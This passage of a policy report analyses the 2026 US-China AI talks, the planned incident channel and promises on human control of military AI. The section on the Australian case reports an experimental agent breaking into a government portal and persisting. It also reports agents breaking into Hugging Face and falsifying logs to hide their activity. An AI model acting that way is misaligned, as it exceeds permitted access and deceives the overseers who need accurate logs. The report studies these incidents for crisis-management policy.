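The first talks took four months to arrange. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that they would take place before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before the visit. Bessent had said beforehand that he was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). Afterwards he called the meeting, which covered trade and AI, "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026).

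The fullest description of the AI part is in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue takes the stage"), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It reports that Bessent and He co-chaired the round, that their teams discussed the risks and public benefits of AI, and that they agreed to set up a channel for major AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year.

Two days before he received Xi, Trump told the United Nations that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's statement at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control. But a deal between two governments does not require the global control that Trump rejected.

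The White House published its list of results late on Friday 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes plans for a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November 2026, and a channel for SI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry listed the same dialogue and channel and also expected an exchange in November. But the ministry wrote "AI" throughout, while the White House claimed that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead.

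Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports that Xi asked the two sides to use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other". Xi did not mention chips in that remark, but export controls on them are the clearest case of one country guarding against the other.

It was unclear whether the dialogue had begun. The White House's phrase "next exchange" suggests that the New York meeting was the first. But on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. Although the ministry had led the Geneva delegation, its spokeswoman Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* ("When will the first meeting of the China-US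 AI dialogue take place?").

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent told a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit group, that he expected the dialogue to include a direct line for serious incidents and an exchange of the two sides' best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the line was working. Shi and Liu (2026), covering the same speech for the Chinese state news agency in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, reported that he said the two countries were still setting up the dialogue.

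The two governments were less friendly in the days before the summit. The US and nine other countries signed a pact on AI supply chains, and on 16 November a reporter asked Mao whether it would affect the meeting. She objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI but said the two sides were still in touch about the summit, according to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* ("Foreign Ministry: the two sides remain in communication about the leaders' meeting", 曾 2026). The US tightened its chip rules the same day.

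Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the countries should coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The readout also reported that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, rather than for AI specifically. The White House had not published a readout by the next day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

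Trump described the result of his talks with Xi to reporters in Washington on 20 November. After warning that super intelligence might be "too super", he said, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails." He gave no details or date, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). Bessent said on television the same day that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

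| Reported outcome in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| A government dialogue on AI | White House list, September | Foreign Ministry, May and September |
| A channel for AI incidents | White House list, September | Foreign Ministry, September |
| Saying "super intelligence" instead of "AI" | White House list, as agreed by both leaders | Ministry's statement keeps "AI" |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, speaking to reporters | Not in the Shenzhen readout |
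| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, on television | Only a general call for human control of AI |
| An action plan for the whole relationship | No readout by 20 November | Shenzhen readout |

The phrase "minimum guardrails" has weaker support than any of these. It comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an unsigned summary on a financial news site, which puts the words in quotation marks without attributing them. The site published it the day before Trump's briefing, so the phrase may come from something he said in Shenzhen. Neither government has endorsed it in writing, and "minimum" may be the writer's own addition.

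There is better evidence for Trump's "joint guardrails" because he mentioned them on the record, but the Chinese government has not confirmed them. It may have heard a friendly remark about a shared interest rather than an agreement. It may also find the idea awkward, because China has argued since before the Geneva talks that the United Nations should lead on AI. Two countries writing rules by themselves would be an even smaller group than the one Mao had complained about three days earlier.

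### The November exchange and the G20

According to the Taiwanese report, the two governments had confirmed a meeting on the 27th for the exchange they had promised by November, and their teams had discussed the agenda and participants in several rounds, some of them online. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. In September, the Korea Times had instead interpreted the promise as referring to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. On that interpretation, the governments kept the promise on 19 November, although the presidents had only an hour and also had to discuss tariffs and Taiwan, which left little time to compare methods of testing models.

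Trump and Xi should meet again within days. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) ("Xi Jinping will take part in the G20 in Florida"). The remark, as Interfax reported it, included no plans for AI. The American hosts have cut back the G20's agenda, and *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who described the summit as a setting for the two presidents to meet. Any news on AI guardrails is therefore more likely to come from their private meeting than from the G20's joint text. Trade will also take up time at that meeting, because the US-China tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

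### Why the Treasury took over

Bessent is the lead American official for relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and was already meeting with He Lifeng about tariffs. The two therefore had a working relationship and scheduled meetings when the presidents wanted talks on AI. According to the Taiwanese report, officials prepared the November round through the same channels that handle trade.

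The Treasury also has its own interest in the subject, because banks are an obvious target for AI-assisted hacking. Bessent said in May that his department was working with the eleven largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software and would move on to smaller banks, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. China's banks face the same threat, so this is one of the easier subjects for two finance officials to discuss.

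The change brought in much more senior officials. Yang Tao ran one department of a ministry, while a vice premier can give instructions to several ministries. Bessent speaks for Trump on China in a way that Chhabra and Center could not for Biden. Trade officials also deal with each other regularly, so AI is now on agendas that neither side can easily drop.

These negotiators have publicly produced far more on trade than on AI. In May the presidents founded the Board of Trade, a body for managing trade in non-sensitive goods, and by September it had a plan for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. It held its first formal meeting, by video, on 13 November, The Straits Times reported. The AI dialogue started from the same summit, but nobody has yet worked out an AI equivalent of a tariff concession.

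The trade channel also has drawbacks, one of which is that each side tends to expect something in return for a concession. China has tied larger purchases of American farm goods to American tariff cuts, and it could similarly ask for looser chip controls in return for cooperation on AI safety. Bessent, who has proposed such cooperation to Chinese officials, is open to this demand because, according to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule that the Commerce Department issued in November. Chinese officials want those controls lifted. Diplomats in Geneva did not keep AI safety and chips separate either, but they had less to offer in exchange.

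Expertise is another problem, because the American office that tests models, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department. Bessent publicly faulted that department in November for failing to blacklist a company in a chip-smuggling investigation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he later played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Still, a serious exchange about testing would need Lutnick's staff to take part.

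The foreign ministers have kept their own channel. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke by telephone on 11 November to prepare for Shenzhen. VOA's summary of the two accounts of the call mentions peace, nuclear weapons and managing differences, but not AI. Oddly, a finance minister announced the pledge on military AI, while the officials who deal with armies and nuclear weapons were talking in a separate channel.

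### What each government wants

The American government wants to stay ahead of China in AI and to keep strong models away from terrorists and criminals. Bessent linked these goals in May. He doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading, and said the plan was to write American best practices and values into the rules and then spread them to the rest of the world. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made a similar point to The Straits Times before Shenzhen, saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve the talks.

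That is a weak basis, because the measured US lead in models is much shorter than the one Trump describes. If he came to believe the measurements, he might decide that talking had become too risky, or that the US needed an agreement. His public remarks suggest the first is more likely.

The Chinese government wants relief from export controls, recognition as an equal and a calm relationship. It has received nothing on chips through these talks. Asia Times quotes a Chinese commentator, Chen, who says that the US will not compromise on any issue China truly cares about and wants "maximum political gain at minimum cost". Chen suspected that Trump's friendliness was a tactic for the November elections and that the policy of containing China would become more obvious afterwards.

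Later events partly support this. The US tightened its chip rules 13 days after the vote. But Trump also flew to Shenzhen after the vote, praised Xi and announced joint guardrails, which would have been unnecessary for a purely electoral tactic.

China has done better on status. A US treasury secretary has called the countries the two AI superpowers, and Trump speaks of rules that he and Xi will make together. Xi has also gained some stability. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the Chinese government sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington, so anything that keeps him engaged is useful to it, whether or not it makes AI safer.

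Each side's main aim would require a large concession from the other. Chinese companies release most of their best models with open weights, so the non-state actors Bessent worries about can use them too. To keep strong models from these actors, China would have to restrict open releases, which have won its companies users around the world. The US would have to give up its most effective means of staying ahead to satisfy China on chips. That leaves steps that demand little of either side, such as comparing test methods and exchanging telephone numbers.

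### Whether the talks restrain anything

So far the talks have not visibly restrained anyone. No text that both governments have published limits what a company may train, test or release. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Geneva round did not visibly restrain anyone either, and two years later almost nothing was left of it.

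Meetings also bring political rewards whether or not they change anything. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei told CNA that Trump "desperately needed a win" after his party's losses in the midterm elections and that Xi gave him a stage. Leaders who can win praise for announcing guardrails have less reason to do the harder work of writing them. A vague announcement can also make the public think somebody is dealing with the problem.

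Supporters of the talks can accept all this because their case does not depend on restraint. As in the stag hunt, talks can help by changing what each side expects of the other, and officials who have never met are likely to expect the worst. The talks also give a government a way to explain an accident before the other side takes it for an attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in Washington, but analysts there valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

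The tariff truce is some evidence that this kind of contact works. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the two sides would not have extended the truce to January without talking. But each side can quickly see whether the other has cut a tariff, while a promise about testing unreleased models would be much harder to check.

On balance the talks are worth having, mainly because they have few downsides. Discussing which dangers to test for reveals almost nothing that the other side could use, and a government would not develop AI faster by leaving the talks. But there is not yet good evidence that the talks have made AI safer. Better evidence would be if both governments published the same text, naming officials, listing subjects and setting a date for the next meeting. The trade negotiators reached roughly that point with the Board of Trade in six months.

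### Who gains, who pays, who can stop it and what it can deliver

Both presidents gain from the official talks. Trump can show results from his friendship with Xi, and the talks put China on an equal footing with the United States, which benefits Xi. The public in both countries would gain if the talks prevented an accident or kept a dangerous model from criminals, but that benefit is still hypothetical. Other countries are not part of the talks, though rules written by the two largest AI powers would affect them.

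Both governments currently give up little by talking. The US loses some consistency, since Trump cites the race with China to argue against regulation at home while discussing guardrails with Xi. China loses some leverage, because each friendly meeting without movement on chips makes it easier for the Americans to offer nothing at the next one. If the guardrails took effect, companies would have to delay releases, or Chinese developers would have to hold back some open models, and they would probably lobby against it.

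Either president can stop the talks by ignoring them, as Trump's administration did in 2025. A crisis over Taiwan could end them faster, as could the collapse of the tariff truce, since the same officials now handle both trade and AI. Congress has less power over the talks. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Yun Sun of the Stimson Center told VOA that Congress can complicate the administration's policy through hearings and investigations, but that Trump's preferences would still matter a great deal. Bessent's departure might do as much damage as a hostile Congress, since the channel depends heavily on him and He Lifeng.

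Over the next year the official talks could realistically produce a working incident channel and an exchange of methods for testing models. They could also give companies and scientists permission to talk to their counterparts with less fear of trouble at home, which no other channel can provide. Limits on how fast or how far either country develops AI would need verification methods that the two governments have not begun to discuss in public.

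## Warning of AI incidents and keeping humans in command of weapons

The incident channel is the most specific promise the two governments have made each other on AI, but each gave it only one sentence in its list of results from the September summit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sentences, which match except for the American term "SI". The governments have published almost nothing about how the channel would work.

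A warning helps only if somebody notices that a system has misbehaved, judges that the other country should know, and reaches an official there who understands the message and believes it.

| Step | What officials have said | What they have not said |
|---|---|---|
| Defining an incident | It must be "serious", in Bessent's description | What makes it serious |
| Detecting it | Nothing | Whether developers must report to their governments |
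| Deciding to notify | Nothing | Which office decides, and when the leaders must know |
| Choosing a line | A direct channel between the two governments | Whether it is a telephone, a mailbox or a duty desk, and who staffs it |
| Writing the message | It should go out promptly | What it must contain |
| Responding | Nothing | Whether the receiver must answer, or hold back while it checks |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described most of these gaps on 17 November. Trump and Xi did not publicly fill them when they met two days later.

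### What counts as an incident, and who would notice

Experts disagree about what should set off a call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says a likely trigger is an autonomous agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh propose an even higher bar, defining an incident as a single event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse at its job.

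The choice matters because many real cases meet some of these definitions but not others. An agent that breaks into a government server and does no damage would set off an alert under Triolo's definition, but probably not under the other two.

Harm may be the wrong thing to measure if the aim is to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, because a harmless intrusion into a military network could be far more dangerous than a costly failure inside one country's own banks. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which draws on a Reuters report from before the summit, describes a proposal that fits this aim more closely. Each side could warn the other about rogue AI anywhere in the world and about any action by an autonomous system that might look like an attack.

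Analysts also disagree about how to treat deliberate attacks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents include attacks that use AI as well as research accidents. Elmgren and Koh would use the channel for misuse by criminals but would have attacks by either state handled elsewhere, since a government is unlikely to warn its rival about its own operation.

Companies will usually learn of an incident before governments do, so Triolo thinks both countries first need rules requiring their major developers to report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh consider reporting in both countries underdeveloped, though China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They would start building the warning channel anyway, because reporting systems could take years to mature.

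Reporting rules would still miss some of the models that matter most. OpenAI could find its agents' break-ins because it keeps records of what its models do. A Chinese developer that releases an open-weight model has no such records for copies that other people run on their own machines. If one of those copies attacked an American hospital, the Chinese government might hear about it from the Americans. A channel for warning the other side about one's own models therefore suits the American way of releasing models better than the Chinese way.

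### Who would make the call

According to the Politico report described earlier, the channel would connect Bessent and He Lifeng. Before the September agreement, Elmgren and Koh suggested assigning it to offices with more technical staff. Under their proposal, the State Department would lead on the American side and CAISI would supply the expertise. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notices about weapons with other governments, and CAISI has agreements to test models from the major American developers. China's Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which has close access to senior leaders.

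Bessent and He can get a decision quickly, but neither is likely to know whether an engineer's explanation makes sense. Technical staff would know, but may need permission to say anything. Sisson proposes bringing in the two presidents quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The governments could also let technical staff send a basic notice without asking permission and leave the harder questions to Bessent and He.

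The two countries have a leaders' hotline and the Defense Telephone Link between their militaries, but Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the military link need 48 hours' notice. An autonomous agent could do a lot in that time. They propose a channel that carries only factual, technical information, commits neither side to act, and stays in regular use between emergencies so that staff know each other and the procedure. They point to existing templates for the messages, such as the OECD's common format for reporting AI incidents.

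### An AI agent in another country's government system

A 2026 incident in Australia shows how slowly a warning can travel, even between friendly countries. An experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). It had trouble finding the figures, and early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurer Medicare.

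Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages:

- By 12 August, up to 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally, during a review of billions of agent runs.
- On 10 September, at least 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there first looked at the email about 36 hours after it arrived.
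- On 15 September Services Australia confirmed the weakness, rated the incident low in impact and took the portal offline.
- On 19 September, nine days after the email, the prime minister's office heard about it.

The news took 92 days to reach the head of government. The first 83 days of delay were inside the company, so a direct line between governments could have shortened only the last nine. This is the best argument for Triolo's view that domestic reporting has to come first.

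The first account was also partly wrong. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. OpenAI later said publicly, according to A News, that the model had accessed credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have responded better.

If the model had broken into a server at China's National Health Commission, Chinese security staff would have seen someone at an American address run commands on the server, read its internal files and settings, and create a small test file, all of which the model did in Australia. Human intruders often leave such a file to find out whether they could plant something larger. The staff would not have recognised the model, because OpenAI had not released it. Since the two countries' intelligence agencies spy on each other's networks,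 a deliberate American operation would have been the natural explanation.

The agent's persistence would make that explanation more convincing. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In a separate incident, VOA reports, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An investigator who found falsified logs would reasonably assume that someone was hiding something.

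Chinese officials would probably treat an AI agent's break-in at a statistics server as espionage, which governments routinely tolerate. A break-in at a power grid or a military network would be more dangerous. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, experts from both countries warn that a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. Automated defences could respond even sooner. Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that Fu Ying founded, also expects rivals that trust each other so little to mistake AI cyber incidents for deliberate escalation.

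### What an alert would have to contain

To prevent such a mistake, the American alert would need at least this much:

- The systems that the agent entered, the times, and the network addresses it used, so that Chinese staff could compare the account with their own logs.
- The developer's name, the task, and an assurance that no part of the US government had ordered the intrusion.
- Everything the agent was known to have read, copied, changed or left behind.
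- Whether it had stopped, and whether other copies might still be running.
- What the Americans did not yet know, and when they would send an update.
- An engineer whom the Chinese staff could call with questions.

The assurance that the government did not order the intrusion matters most and is the hardest to believe, because a government that had ordered it would say the same thing. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Chinese officials think one in ten such intrusions is an accident, and that the US always sends an alert when it is. If the US also falsely claims an accident in one in ten of its deliberate intrusions, an alert raises the chance that this one was an accident from 10% to 53%. If it does so in half of them, the chance rises only to 18%. One government's spies could therefore ruin the channel by using it for cover stories.

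An alert is also very credible if it arrives before the other side has noticed anything, because a spy would have no reason to send it. The same message sent a day after the other side protests looks like an excuse. The developer therefore has to tell its own government quickly, even when its first account will contain mistakes like the one OpenAI made.

Elmgren and Koh would exclude attribution (who was behind an incident) from the channel. This makes sense for accusations, but a government's warning about its own agent is useful mainly because it identifies who was behind the incident. The rule would therefore need an exception for governments that want to acknowledge responsibility.

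A government has reasons not to send a warning, since it would be admitting to a break-in that the other government could publicise, and its account might reveal what an unreleased model can do. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan suggests starting with technical details that reveal little, but warns that distrust could slow even this.

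### What earlier crisis lines had

Officials often describe the channel as a hotline, after the line that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, diplomats had found that ordinary messages were too slow for a nuclear confrontation. According to a 2024 Lawfare article arguing for an AI hotline, the Soviet embassy in Washington depended on a telegraph messenger.

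The short 1963 agreement specified teleprinters at both ends, a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link through Tangier. The line was working ten weeks after the two governments signed. The White House announced the AI channel ten weeks ago, and neither the US nor China has said that it works.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with behaviour as well as communication. American and Soviet warships had been following each other at close range, sometimes colliding. The agreement barred captains from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks and from shining searchlights at their bridges. The rules described specific actions, so officers could tell a breach from normal behaviour. Each side gave several days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping, and the two navies met every year to review incidents.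 The meetings were between naval professionals and received little publicity, which helped them continue after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

For AI, similar rules might ban test agents from the other country's government networks or require developers to label their agents' traffic so defenders could identify it. The two governments have not publicly discussed either idea. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, also considers the new channel alongside Cold War confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce misunderstanding between rivals.

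Christopher LaRoche draws on the same history in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to EconoTimes's summary, he argues that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for when an incident calls for a notice and no common understanding of how to respond. A technical event could then look like an attack even if the line works. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, by Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), finds no working criteria worldwide for deciding when an AI incident should go beyond national handling. It proposes a common framework that would leave each country free to respond under its own laws.

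The 1963 hotline had no criteria either, but it connected heads of government, who could decide for themselves what deserved a message. Without a written rule, a duty officer who notices something odd will probably wait for a superior. LaRoche's point about criteria is therefore stronger if technical staff run the channel than if Bessent and He do. The criteria could begin as a short list of obvious cases, such as any AI agent that enters the other country's military or power networks.

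The record of American calls to China is a more discouraging precedent. According to Elmgren and Koh, Chinese officials did not answer the hotline after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left the defence link unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

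The 1999 case resembles the example of the stray agent. The US said it had hit the embassy by mistake and wanted to explain, but the Chinese government was too angry to take the call, so better equipment would not have helped. This is why Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the AI channel, since China tends to suspend military contacts first. The Straits Times reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University instead wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, because automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for people to intervene. Both arguments are reasonable, since a military line would reach the people who control the response and a civilian one is more likely to be open when relations are tense. The two governments could have both for very little money.

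Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find a more hopeful example in the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But China cancelled these talks too after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed only in 2024. This suggests that a narrow channel can recover after a crisis, but Americans would want a crisis line to work during one.

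### Three promises about military AI

The incident channel is for accidents that have already happened, but the two governments have also made promises about military decisions that might prevent some accidents. The oldest and best documented dates from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own readouts. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the White House's senior director for arms control, discusses the years of American effort behind the statement, which he does not regard as a formal agreement.

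The promise covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still scan satellite images for launches, judge whether a warning is real and rank the possible responses. A president with ten minutes to decide would depend heavily on that work. Tsinghua CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two sides to agree on red lines. Jiang has suggested red lines that would bar AI from deciding independently to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Sisson, who belongs to the same unofficial dialogue, would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategic infrastructure.

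Neither side can check the other's promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, concludes that verifying limits of this kind would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. Inspectors would have to examine some of a country's most secret systems, and the country could change the software after they left. From outside, an order approved by a person looks the same as one issued by a machine. The promise may well hold anyway, because no leader wants a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without permission. For the same reason, it probably changes little about what either country would do.

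At the September 2026 summit, the two governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. China had already called in May for better use of military channels. The work is not specifically about AI, and although both sides announced it, they have not published a text. The usual result would be a memorandum, like the one their defence ministries signed in 2014 on encounters between ships and aircraft. Routine tests of a new line cannot show whether the other side will answer in a crisis. A dispute over rank could also slow the work. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* notes that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, went to Beijing in May but apparently had no separate meeting with China's defence minister, probably because the US has long avoided treating the minister as his equal.

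The November 2026 understanding covers the widest range of decisions but has the weakest evidence behind it. Bessent announced it after the Shenzhen summit, and China's readout does not confirm it. In his CNBC interview, as Reuters reported it, he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Some ships' defences can already shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for a person, which could violate the first version but not the second.

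Nobody has defined "major" or "involved" either. Jiang has urged both countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Military planners have reasons to choose the loosest meaning. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing strikes in the war with Iran.

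A near miss in that war shows that human involvement may guarantee little. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report in spring 2026 that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo and got a fabricated answer, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The analyst then used AI again to format the report and sent it up the chain of command. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials looked at the report more closely and stopped the operation.

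Humans made every decision in this case, so it would have satisfied even the strictest version of Bessent's promise. Humans also caught the mistake, which is a good reason to keep them involved. But they nearly boarded a Chinese ship because each of them trusted the information passed up to them. Four sources told CNN about the episode, and some said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. Requiring analysts to mark AI-generated claims and trace them to a source would have helped more here than promising that a human gives the order.

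### Who gains, who pays, who can stop it and what it can deliver

Both governments gain from a working channel. American companies run many of the most capable agents, so the US is more likely to have to explain an accident, and it benefits if China believes the explanation. China gains early notice of intrusions that its own staff might miss. Hospitals, power companies and other operators would benefit most from quick warnings, if the government passes them on. The military promises benefit both presidents, since a machine that acted without permission would take a decision away from them.

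Most of the burden would fall on AI developers. They would have to monitor their models more closely, report embarrassing failures within hours instead of months, and accept that a foreign government might learn about those failures. The governments would pay for a few technical staff and risk exposing secrets. Neither government has publicly named a weapon or procedure that it changed to keep these promises, which suggests that their armed forces have given up almost nothing so far.

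Either government can make the channel useless by not answering, as China has done with older lines, or by using it to lie. Developers can also make it useless by reporting incidents late. The military promises are even easier to abandon, since a government could break them in secret and its rival might never know.

Within a year, the channel could have a named office on each side, a duty officer at all hours, a short list of incidents each side must report to the other, and a monthly test call. That would help with break-ins that unfold over days, such as the one in Australia, but would do little in a crisis that lasts minutes, when the best protection is a defender who does not retaliate automatically. The two militaries could make the promises on human control more useful by comparing how they check AI-generated intelligence, which they could do without showing each other any weapons.

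## International bodies where both countries have a seat

American and Chinese officials also meet in organisations with dozens of other members, where both governments can accept the same text without making a bilateral agreement. A host country or neutral chair usually circulates a draft and revises it until nobody objects. Each government can then tell its public that it joined the rest of the world rather than made a concession to its rival.

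Large gatherings also give the two presidents a reason to travel to the same city. Summits of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) were the occasion for the 2023 promise to start the Geneva talks, the 2024 nuclear promise and the 2026 meeting in Shenzhen, though APEC itself decided none of this.

### The AI summits

Britain hosted the first in a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China over the objections of his predecessor, Liz Truss, and both the US and China signed the summit's declaration. China did not sign the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the US did not sign the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025.

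| Summit text | US | China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | The most capable models could do catastrophic harm |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Deciding when a model's risks become severe |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Spreading the benefits of AI |

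In Paris, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry. A year later the same administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with China and 86 other countries and organisations (Fortune, 2026). The declaration was easy to endorse because it contains no concrete commitments, only voluntary projects such as pooling research capacity (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026).

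The two governments therefore agreed on less in 2026 than in 2023. The 2023 Bletchley declaration was not binding either, but it identified a danger. By the 2026 New Delhi summit, the summits had shifted their focus from hazards to sharing AI's benefits around the world, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026).

### Two resolutions in 2024

The clearest case of both governments backing the same text is the UN General Assembly resolution of 21 March 2024 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. American diplomats drafted it and spent about three months on it, including 42 hours of group negotiations and many more hours with individual countries, and took suggestions from some 120 governments. They limited the text to non-military AI, which removed the hardest subject, and added promises to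 help poorer countries gain access to the technology.

On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and this time the US co-sponsored. The text included a call for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which a Chinese diplomat could quote against US export controls. The US accepted it anyway, probably because General Assembly resolutions create no legal duty. The US expanded its chip controls again that December.

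Neither resolution changed what either country did at home, but they made it easier to set up permanent bodies. In September 2024, UN members promised in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy, to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations on the details, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, and the Assembly approved both bodies by consensus in August 2025.

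The Trump administration could have forced a vote on the AI text but let it through. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that, at the same sitting, the US cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

American acceptance did not last. In September 2025 the administration rejected international oversight of AI at the UN, although Trump hoped the UN could play "a constructive role" in a project to use AI against biological weapons. The State Department told NBC News (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*) that it wanted "like-minded nations" to work together on AI that reflects their shared values.

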